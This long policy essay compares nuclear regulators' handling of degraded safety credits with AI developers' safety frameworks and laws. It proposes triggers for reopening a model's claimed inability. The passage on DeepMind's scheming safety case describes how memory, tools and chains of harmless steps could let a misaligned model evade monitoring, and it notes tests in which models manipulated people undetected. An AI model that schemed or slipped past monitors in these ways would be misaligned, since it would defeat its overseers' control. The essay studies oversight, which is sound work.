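Used reactor fuel sits in deep pools of water, and operators must prevent it from starting a chain reaction. They calculate a multiplication factor, k, the average number of fissions each fission causes. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. Many operators stored fuel more densely by fitting the racks with panels of Boraflex, a silicone polymer filled with boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons. They took credit for the panels when showing that k would stay at or below 0.95 even if the pool held pure water.

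In 1987 the operator of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois found gaps in its panels. Radiation from the fuel was making the polymer shrink and crack. Operators later found that, after enough radiation, pool water could slowly dissolve the material and carry the absorber away. This released silica into the water, so rising silica levels were an indirect sign of damage inside the racks.

In June 1996 the NRC used its power to demand information and sent Generic Letter 96-04 to reactor operators. It asked operators with Boraflex racks to assess the condition of their panels, state whether they could maintain the 5 per cent margin in pure water, and explain what they would do if they couldn't. The NRC didn't need to show that restoring the margin was worth the cost, because the plants' licences already required that margin.

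Many operators moved the credit to the boron dissolved in the pool water. Pressurised-water reactors already kept boron in their pools, but the original calculations generally ignored it in normal conditions. In 1998 the NRC adopted section 50.68, which lets an operator count this boron if k is no higher than 0.95 with it and below 1 without it. Suppose damage to the panels raises k in pure water from 0.94 to 0.97. The rack then fails the original requirement, but it passes the alternative one if the dissolved boron brings k down to 0.90. The operator then has to make sure that the boron stays in the water.

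Boiling-water reactors, the other main American type, have no boron in their pool water, so their operators needed a different remedy, such as inserting new absorber panels. Some operators of both types gave up all credit for Boraflex. Others kept partial credit, calculated how much absorber was left, and periodically measured the panels to check the calculation. In 2016 the NRC issued another generic letter, which asked how operators monitored neutron absorbers of every kind.

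Operators withdrew credit in some pools and reduced it in others. They did not have to empty the pools because another protection was available. The July 2026 proposal would keep the limits on k but allow licences to permit fuel with up to nearly 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with 5 per cent under the present rule. More highly enriched fuel is generally more reactive, so operators who use it will probably depend more on the remaining absorbers.

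### Leak-before-break and cracked welds

Designers of early plants had to assume that a large coolant pipe might snap and whip around, damaging equipment nearby, so they installed heavy restraints and shields. Since 1987, a rule called General Design Criterion 4 has allowed operators to leave out these protections if an analysis approved by the NRC shows that the pipe is extremely unlikely to rupture. The argument, known as leak-before-break, is that a crack would leak enough for operators to notice and shut the reactor down long before the pipe broke.

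The usual analysis includes a safety factor of 10 on the leak rate and 2 on the crack length. If a plant can detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, analysts calculate how long a crack would have to be to leak 10 gallons a minute. If the answer is 5 inches, they must show that the pipe could survive a crack of at least 10 inches.

NRC guidance excluded pipes susceptible to stress-corrosion cracking from leak-before-break approval. Such a crack may grow a long way around the inside of a pipe before it comes through the wall, so the pipe could be close to breaking when it begins to leak. When the NRC approved leak-before-break for many main coolant pipes, engineers didn't expect this cracking in welds made with Alloys 82 and 182, the weld metals associated with Alloy 600.

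In October 2000 workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found deposits of boric acid from a leaking weld of this kind in a main coolant pipe. The crack ran mainly lengthwise, but the leak had been too small to set off the monitoring alarms. In 2006 ultrasonic testing at Wolf Creek in Kansas found signs of cracks running around several welds on the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. The NRC's initial calculations suggested that, in some cases, there might be little or no time between a leak and a rupture. Most leak-before-break approvals covered larger pipes, but many of those pipes had welds made of the same metals.

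In 2007 the NRC obtained formal commitments from operators to inspect or reinforce the pressuriser welds and to monitor leaks more closely in the meantime. It initially wanted the work finished that year, but the industry then produced a more detailed analysis showing there would be more time between leak and rupture, and the NRC let nine plants wait for planned shutdowns in spring 2008. In 2011 it required regular inspection of the wider group of welds. Operators also covered many welds with more resistant metal or treated them to reduce the stress.

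The NRC kept the existing leak-before-break approvals, so the plants retained the credit, with added inspection. But the argument for the credit changed considerably, from relying on tough metal and leak detection to also depending on finding cracks early and protecting vulnerable welds. The NRC and the industry developed a new computer code to estimate the probability of rupture, and by 2021 its results supported the view that the main pipes remained extremely unlikely to rupture. A sceptic could reasonably object that the plants had kept the credit for years before this analysis existed, even though the NRC's own guidance ruled out pipes with this kind of cracking.

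The new section 50.46a would extend similar credit but specify in advance how a plant might lose it. Operators could use less cautious assumptions to analyse breaks above a certain size in the largest coolant pipes, because the rule would treat such breaks as very unlikely. In return, an operator would have to inspect a sample of the welds most likely to fail, before using the new rule and again in every inspection interval. If the operator found any degradation, it would have to assess whether the assumed break size was still valid.

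Under the assessment suggested in the NRC's request for comments, the operator would have to show that the flaws gave less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a break above the assumed size. If the flaws were evidence of continuing damage, the operator would also have to move all similar welds into a stricter inspection category.

### Floods and earthquakes after Fukushima

The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. American plants also relied on flood and earthquake estimates from their original licensing, some of them decades old. On 12 March 2012 the NRC wrote to every operating plant under section 50.54(f), asking operators to re-evaluate both hazards with the methods and guidance then used for new reactors, and to inspect their existing protection against the hazards in their licences.

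The NRC sought these re-evaluations through information requests, though people sometimes describe them as orders. On the same day, it issued separate orders that did require changes. One required operators to prepare ways of cooling the fuel after an extreme event, which in practice meant portable pumps and generators and connections for them. The NRC justified this order as necessary for adequate protection, so the order didn't have to pass the cost test.

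At most sites, operators found at least one kind of flood that could exceed what the plant's licence assumed. Many also calculated stronger earthquake shaking than the original design allowed for. The NRC asked operators to show that the plant's existing margins or its new emergency equipment could cope, rather than automatically replacing the old values in the licensing basis. Some plants also had to complete detailed studies of earthquake risk. The NRC closed most of these reviews without ordering a change to the design basis.

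The NRC's draft of a permanent rule would have required operators to protect the emergency equipment against the re-evaluated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement and leave the matter to plant-by-plant review. The draft also required operators to be able to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors or fuel pools at once. NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* records an objection that the NRC had not shown this to be necessary for adequate protection, and the NRC also removed this requirement.

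The plants therefore kept formal credit for their original flood and earthquake analyses, and the additional equipment provided protection in case those analyses were wrong. There was good reason to require portable equipment first, because it is useful against many hazards, including ones nobody has predicted. But a plant's design-basis flood could still be lower than the one its operator now calculated with better methods. The 2012 letter required operators to find out how much the hazard estimates had changed, but it did not specify in advance how large a change would remove the credit.

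### Regulatory stability and prompt reopening

Operators have good reasons for wanting a stable licensing basis. They spend billions of dollars on a plant that regulators have accepted, and each later modification costs money and may introduce new faults. Draft NRC guidance defends formal review of backfits on the grounds of discipline, predictability and sensible use of resources. Stability can also encourage honesty, because an operator that had to repeat its whole analysis after every error would have an incentive not to look for errors. Under the 50-degree rule, it can report small errors once a year without reanalysing anything.

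The present US government wants more regulatory stability. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC estimates that its July 2026 proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, though only part of the proposal concerns such changes. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules on contested hearings, which set strict deadlines for proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026. The rules cover licence amendments, which operators may need when they replace a credited feature, but the new scheduling tracks don't apply to enforcement.

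The argument for reopening cases promptly is that delay leaves other people exposed to a risk nobody has approved. Nine years passed between the discovery of gaps in Boraflex and the generic letter, and 11 between the leak at V.C. Summer and mandatory inspections of similar welds. Operators and the NRC were investigating both problems during that time, and neither caused a disaster, but that doesn't show the delays were safe.

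To reopen a safety case promptly, a regulator also needs enough experienced staff to judge the answers it receives. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced. If the NRC has fewer experts, it will reopen cases more slowly, even though it keeps the same powers to demand information.

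The 50-degree rule reconciles the two arguments better than the other provisions. An operator has to report within weeks, when it may know little except that its calculated result has changed, but it can propose a schedule for the more expensive reanalysis. The backfit rule's cost test is harder to defend as a model for deciding whether to reopen a case, because estimating the benefit of a change requires much of the analysis that reopening is meant to produce. The test is better suited to choosing improvements once the investigation is complete and adequate protection is no longer in doubt.

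Temporary protection can also make it safer to wait. Operators monitored leaks more closely while engineers studied the Wolf Creek findings, and they installed portable equipment while recalculating flood and earthquake hazards. But a temporary measure can remove the pressure to finish the investigation. Under the backfit rule, the NRC may consider in its analysis whether a change is interim or final and, if it is interim, what justifies imposing it on that basis. Giving an interim measure an expiry date would force the operator and the NRC to return to the original claim.

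## What developers' policies and laws require when elicitation improves

AI developers mostly have no deadline for reporting that someone has found a better way to draw out what an existing model can do, whereas an American nuclear operator has 30 days to report a significant error in its cooling calculations. Most of AI developers' duties begin when they release or modify a model, and a better elicitation method doesn't change the model. The clearest exception is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which may require a developer to repeat its risk assessment because testing methods have improved.

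### Developers' own policies

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to cover every publicly deployed model, so Anthropic must review old models even if they haven't changed. But it may analyse similar models together, and it doesn't promise to repeat old tests with new methods. In the August 2026 report, the discussion of misaligned models starts on page 17. The section on all models other than Mythos 5 and one unreleased model starts on page 75 and takes up at most two pages.

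The schedule can also leave about seven months between a new technique appearing and the first report that could cover it. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and a technique might appear the day after that date. In the earlier invented example, a model with a margin of two doublings needed a re-test within five months.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis between reports in two situations, neither of which covers an old model with a new scaffold. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model analysed before, and it then has 30 days to publish. Better elicitation could lead to such a finding about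 a model that nobody had analysed, but old models have normally been analysed already. The second rule also doesn't cover chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and how to act on it. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. This matters for elicitation because a published scaffold may make many models more dangerous at once, so an old model's absolute risk can rise while its marginal risk stays the same. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant absolute risks regardless of marginal risk.

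In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Earlier versions of the policy covered elicitation in more detail than version 3.4 does. The 2024 version required testers to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change a model's results. A claim about what a fixed model cannot do needs a similar estimate. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises more generally to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and it can decide for itself whether and how much to allow for future techniques.

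OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the problem more directly. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. OpenAI commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. Of the company policies discussed here, this comes closest to a duty to respond to better elicitation, but it is weak because OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed and could update the tests for its next model without retesting the previous one.

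OpenAI also reapplies the framework if it changes how people can use an existing model so much that the earlier assessment no longer fits, for example by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. An outsider's scaffold wouldn't count, because it changes nothing that OpenAI controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for models awaiting release, and they set no deadline for adding safeguards to a model found to be High only after release.

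These details come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but in November Business Standard still described the company's tests as part of the framework, without giving a version number.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that allow for the time between tests. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a threshold should flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing, which is much the same idea as an elicitation margin. The first version, from 2024, aimed for a test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. DeepMind has since dropped that interval and intends to test its most powerful models regularly, so an older model could fall outside this plan while people are still using it.

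The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework requires testers to allow for the tools and scaffolds that attackers could currently use. This is sensible for a test on one date, but it makes no provision for later scaffolds, which is a serious omission for a company that has released the weights of many models. Meta also bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, according to a passage quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If a new scaffold made an old Meta model and five rival models equally dangerous, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable the scenario. Meta undertakes to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and it can't reduce the risk, but this wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

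### European and American law

The EU's Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Meta declined to sign in July 2025. The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

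Signatories to the Code must define capability tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. So every signatory makes something like an inability claim. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer explains in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If it later has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report. The Code's examples of what could undermine it include serious incidents, near misses, new tools, more computation at the time of use, and material improvements in methods of evaluating models. The last example applies even when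 the model has not changed, and is the nearest equivalent in AI to the 50-degree rule for reactors, though it sets no number or fixed deadline.

A separate rule requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. When a report credits a model's inability, this exception could defeat the purpose of the schedule, because it seems to let the developer assume, without testing, that nothing has changed. A cautious developer would use the exception only after re-testing the model with current elicitation methods.

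California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, these reports include risk assessments and any outside testing. A better scaffold for an unmodified model doesn't trigger a framework review or a new transparency report. The law doesn't require developers to promise to re-test old models, but a developer that makes this promise in its framework must keep it.

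SB 53 may still discourage a developer from repeating a claim it no longer believes, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether a developer breaks the law by leaving an old report on its website after learning that the model can do what the report said it could not, but repeating the claim in a new document would be much harder to defend.

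New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities and in industry best practice. Better elicitation could have counted as either kind of change. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, which requires developers to review their frameworks every year.

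| Text | Must the developer act if only elicitation has improved? | Interval for released models | Who decides | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not at once, but the next Risk Report must cover the model | 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A published judgment on whether the benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reassesses evaluations as needed | None fixed | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards at High, including during development at Critical |
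| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No express duty | "Regular" tests of the most powerful models | Internal governance bodies | Further review and safeguards at a critical level |
| Meta, 2025 version | No express duty | None fixed | Company leadership | Stops development if it can't reduce a critical risk |
| EU Code | Yes, if the improvement materially undermines the justification | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | New assessment and report; possible fines under the AI Act |
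| California's SB 53 | No | Yearly review of the framework | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yearly review of the framework | Developer | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The policies and laws differ mainly in what triggers a review. California and New York tie most of their duties to a new or modified model, while the EU's Code ties one to the developer's reasons for thinking a model safe. Only the EU's approach suits an inability claim, because new evidence can undermine those reasons even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's schedule is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a new technique.

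American developers also write much of the legal standard they must meet. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers for breaching their own frameworks, and that it is unclear what counts as a breach. A developer whose framework promised to re-test every old model each quarter would therefore take on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoided. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so missing one of the policy's deadlines might embarrass Anthropic without breaking California's law. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and applies the relevant parts of it in a second document for regulators. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on model reporting, critical safety incidents and assessment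 of the framework itself.

These laws also leave out many of the models for which designed inability matters most. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. By the formula used earlier, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, roughly 18,000 times less than California's threshold and 1,800 times less than the EU's. The Commission can designate smaller general-purpose models, but a model that handles only proteins probably isn't general-purpose. If the developer of such a model claimed that a filter had made it safe, and someone then reversed the filter for $79, these provisions might not require the developer to revise the claim.

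### Independent comparisons

METR's December 2025 comparison of 12 companies' policies lists nine companies with provisions on when or how often to test, and seven of those nine also have provisions on drawing out a model's full capabilities. The other two, Magic and Naver, have a testing schedule but no elicitation provision, so they could comply by repeating an outdated test. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA have neither. These counts record only whether a policy addresses a subject at all, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

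Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. According to the underlying standard, developers should check over time whether their safeguards still work, because better scaffolding or new attacks may require stronger ones even if a model's capabilities stay the same.

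That kind of monitoring is scored under risk treatment, a broader category that also includes security and safeguards. The median score in that category was 21 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17 per cent, and such a company would have scored only 39 per cent. Copying competitors would achieve less there, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of the work well.

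Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a developer may do more or less than it promises. They also report that some companies have weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes and reasons. Anthropic publishes such a log. When it moved from testing every three months to every six, it explained that the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, a real trade-off that critics can dispute.

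The findings on who makes the decisions are more worrying for inability claims. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. An employee whose job depends on a product's success is badly placed to insist that the company withdraw credit for the product's inability.

### Where designed inability fits

None of these policies and laws sets separate conditions for crediting an inability that a developer produced by design. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come fairly close for misaligned models. Anthropic accepts that a developer's argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible, and expects developers to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But it doesn't distinguish an inability produced by design from one found through testing.

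The Code treats the filtering of training data as one possible safety mitigation. It requires mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, to a degree that suits how the model is released. A developer that relies on a filter in an open-weight model should therefore have to show how hard the filter's effects are to reverse. If the developer presented the filtered model's low score only as evidence of its capability tier, the question of reversal might never come up. Classifying a designed inability as a mitigation also gives the developer a further reason to reopen the case, because the Code requires a review of the whole framework when mitigations become materially less effective.

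Companies have put more visible effort into testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties run between April and September and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

### Cases close to a withdrawal

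Several developers' judgments about their models' capabilities have been challenged, but none of the following cases involves a developer withdrawing an inability claim about a released model because elicitation improved.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore still claimed inability but no longer relied on that claim alone, in effect giving it less credit. But it made this change because new models were becoming more capable, and the extra reports did not cover older models.

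An outside reviewer, METR, has also questioned one of Anthropic's judgments after the fact. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, which had access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. Even a good external review may therefore come too late to affect how a developer uses a model in its first months.

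Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, according to that model's system card. The two statements are compatible, but they show that a company can stop claiming to be below a threshold while still claiming that each model it sells is below it.

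OpenAI acted fastest, on Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, based on results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day. If Astra had already been released, the finding would have meant restricting a product customers had paid for instead of delaying its release.

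Developers may have withdrawn credit from older models without announcing it. A company can add a classifier to an old model or retire it early for many reasons, and it usually has no duty to disclose that a new scaffold was one of them. Such a change would be much harder to make unnoticed if developers had to publish each re-test of a credited inability, including its date and methods.

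## Triggers for reopening the case and what follows

A developer can write reopening triggers into a model's safety case before release, without waiting for a law to require them. Each trigger is a finding that obliges the developer to re-examine the case. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to judgment. Staff may update a safety case "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and Stelling and colleagues note that the company could explain in more detail what would make an update necessary.

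None of the policies and laws discussed so far contains a full list of triggers for reopening the case for a credited inability, so the thresholds and deadlines in this table are proposals.

| Trigger | Evidence | Threshold for reopening | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test result | A valid re-test with current methods | Half the original margin has gone | Report within 30 days |
| Cheaper recovery | Someone reproduces the technique on the model or a close equivalent | Cost falls below a figure set at release | Report within 30 days |
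| Confirmed incident | An expert finds the model's help correct and beyond the credited level | One case | Interim limits within 2 days, report within 15 |
| Changed deployment | The decision to make the change | Any tool, data source or fine-tuning access missing from the original tests | Before the change takes effect |
| Accumulated small changes | A running log | Their combined effect reaches another trigger's threshold | 30 days after the entry that crosses it |
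| Defect in the argument | A written objection to a claim the case depends on | The developer has no adequate answer | Answer within 30 days or reopen |

The 30-day limit comes from the nuclear rule on cooling calculations, and it applies to submitting a report, not to finishing the investigation. In the earlier example, the new scaffold halved a 30-point margin, which would be enough to reopen the case even with 15 points left. If the remaining margin might run out before the developer could retest and respond, the developer should reopen the case sooner.

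The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets incident-reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A near miss has no such deadline. For an inability claim, the deadline should run from when an expert confirms what the model did, whether or not it caused harm.

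A change in deployment is the easiest trigger to apply because developers make the change themselves. If a deliberate change undermines the justification for a model, the Code requires a full new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. Adding a search tool to a filtered model should count as such a change.

Small changes are easier to miss. If four new techniques each cut the cost of restoring a capability by 30 per cent, none looks alarming alone, but if their effects compound, they reduce a cost of $100,000 to about $24,000. Combined gains in test scores are harder to predict, because a better prompt and a larger token budget might each add 4 points alone but 12 together. Once the separate gains in the log could plausibly meet a trigger together, the developer should test the combination.

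### A defect in the argument: Google DeepMind's scheming case

A safety case can also fail because its reasoning was wrong from the start. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

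DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances. It also argues, based on tests, that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini can't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it is misaligned.

The reviewers cite two accidents against the first part. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change and the ordinary checks failed. A model with the same access might do comparable damage without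 hiding anything.

The strength of this objection depends on the definition of severe harm. DeepMind has elsewhere described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale, without giving an exact threshold, so the reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet even that threshold. CrowdStrike's does, though DeepMind could reasonably deny that it significantly harmed humanity. DeepMind could answer part of the objection by defining severe harm, and a safety case needs that definition anyway.

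The objections to the second part are more damaging to an inability claim. DeepMind tested the model mostly in isolation, but a deployed system may have memory, tools and software that links many actions. An appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains how these could make up for what the model lacks. Accumulated context could give it situational awareness, and a series of individually harmless steps could escape monitoring without much skill at stealth. The reviewers also judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support and that two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

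Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

DeepMind had limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to any measurable condition. The company also had commercial reasons to improve situational awareness and planning, because they make a model more useful. The reviewers recommend that developers define re-evaluation triggers and state which changes would invalidate a case. They warn that without such a mechanism, even a good case "degrades silently".

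The review appeared almost a year after the case, which was meant to hold for four months. Three months of part-time work would have taken up most of that period. External reviewers can therefore reopen a short-lived case in time only if they start before release or work much faster.

It isn't clear that the findings would have justified withdrawing credit. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. Some of their objections concern notation, which a developer can correct without reopening the case. But under the proposed trigger, the gap between the tested model and the deployed system would reopen the case unless DeepMind had an answer, even though the gap doesn't show that Gemini could scheme.

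### Reopening a case and withdrawing credit

Reopening a case means re-examining a claim, while withdrawing credit means no longer relying on it. The two should have different burdens of proof. Reopening a case should require showing only that a trigger has occurred, not that the model is dangerous. The EU's Code similarly requires only reasonable grounds.

Once the case is reopened, the burden of proof should fall on the developer. If it can't show by the deadline that the inability still holds at the credited level, it should withdraw the credit, even if nobody has proved that the model has the capability. The reason for this proposal is that the developer chose to rely on the inability and has the model weights, training data and usage records that outsiders lack.

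A single doubtful claim can weaken a whole case considerably. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small fragment of a cyberattack case based on the template from Goemans and colleagues. The fragment had seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If a new finding reduced confidence in one component to 90 per cent, confidence in the conclusion would fall to

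0.993⁶ × 0.90 ≈ 0.86.

The chance that the conclusion is wrong would rise from 5 to 14 per cent, although each component would still probably be true. So a developer may have to withdraw credit for an inability that is probably real. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion depends on all of them. Several different arguments for the same claim would make a case less fragile. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found it hard to put credible numbers on such judgments, so a probability like this would be a poor trigger on its own.

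Withdrawal can be partial. If a new technique restores a filtered capability through fine-tuning, the developer can withdraw credit for customers who can fine-tune the model and keep it for those who can only send messages. If a search tool supplies the missing knowledge, the developer may be able to keep credit for the version without search. The developer should have to show what caused the failure and why the remaining users can't exploit it. If it doesn't know the cause, or finds that the filter never removed the knowledge, it should withdraw all credit.

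Credit is hard to restore to a model that hasn't changed, because a published elicitation technique remains available. Getting the same results from the old tests would therefore not justify restoring credit. The developer would need to show that the finding was mistaken, for example because other teams couldn't reproduce it or experts found the model's answers wrong. Otherwise, the developer could narrow the claim to a more restricted deployment, or train a new model with a better filter and write a new case. Someone who doesn't work on the product should approve any restoration.

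### Thresholds for recovery cost

Suppose a developer credits a filter because restoring the missing capability would cost an attacker $100,000. Most of that would have to be data and skilled labour, since computation alone was cheap in the published recovery experiments. The developer commits to reopening the case if the cost falls to $30,000 and to withdrawing credit if it falls to $10,000. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a threshold K after

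t = ln(100,000 / K) / ln r years.

If it falls sixfold a year, it reaches $30,000 after about 8 months and $10,000 after about 15. All these figures, including the rate, are invented. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly fall in cost | Reopening (months) | Withdrawal (months) | Time between them (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 20.8 | 39.9 | 19.0 |
| Threefold | 13.2 | 25.2 | 12.0 |
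| Sixfold | 8.1 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Twelvefold | 5.8 | 11.1 | 5.3 |

The withdrawal threshold should depend on the attackers that the safety case covers and what they could plausibly spend. The reopening threshold should then give the developer enough time to respond. If investigating and adding safeguards takes a years,

reopening threshold = withdrawal threshold × rᵃ.

If the cost falls sixfold a year and the developer takes six months to respond, the developer would need to reopen the case at $10,000 × 6^0.5, or about $24,500. A threshold of $30,000 leaves a small margin. If the cost falls twelvefold a year, the developer would need to reopen at about $34,600, so $30,000 would be too low.

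The developer also loses time if it estimates the cost only occasionally. If the cost falls sixfold a year and the developer estimates it every six months, it would find a cost of about $41,000 in month 6 and do nothing. In month 12 it would find about $17,000, with little more than three months left before withdrawal. With quarterly estimates, it would find about $26,000 in month 9 and could act with more than six months left.

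Costs may also drop suddenly. Suppose someone publishes a good fine-tuning dataset in month 6, which cuts the cost fivefold, from about $41,000 to $8,200. The cost falls below both thresholds on the same day, so the developer has to withdraw credit with no time to investigate. A threefold cut, to about $13,600, would reopen the case immediately and leave only two months before withdrawal if the cost kept falling at its previous rate. A developer whose case depends on scarce data should therefore prepare substitute safeguards before it needs them.

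A successful recovery of the capability sets only an upper limit on the resources needed, since another method might need fewer. One reproduced recovery can therefore justify withdrawing credit for inability, but a claim that recovery still takes substantial resources needs much broader evidence.

### Responding to a reopened case

A developer that reopens a case can impose interim limits before deciding whether to shut the model down. It could switch off fine-tuning, remove a search tool, lower token limits or admit only vetted users. The limits should match the finding. For instance, lower token limits help against a technique that needs long attempts but do little against one that works in a single reply. Each limit should also have an expiry date so that the developer finishes the investigation.

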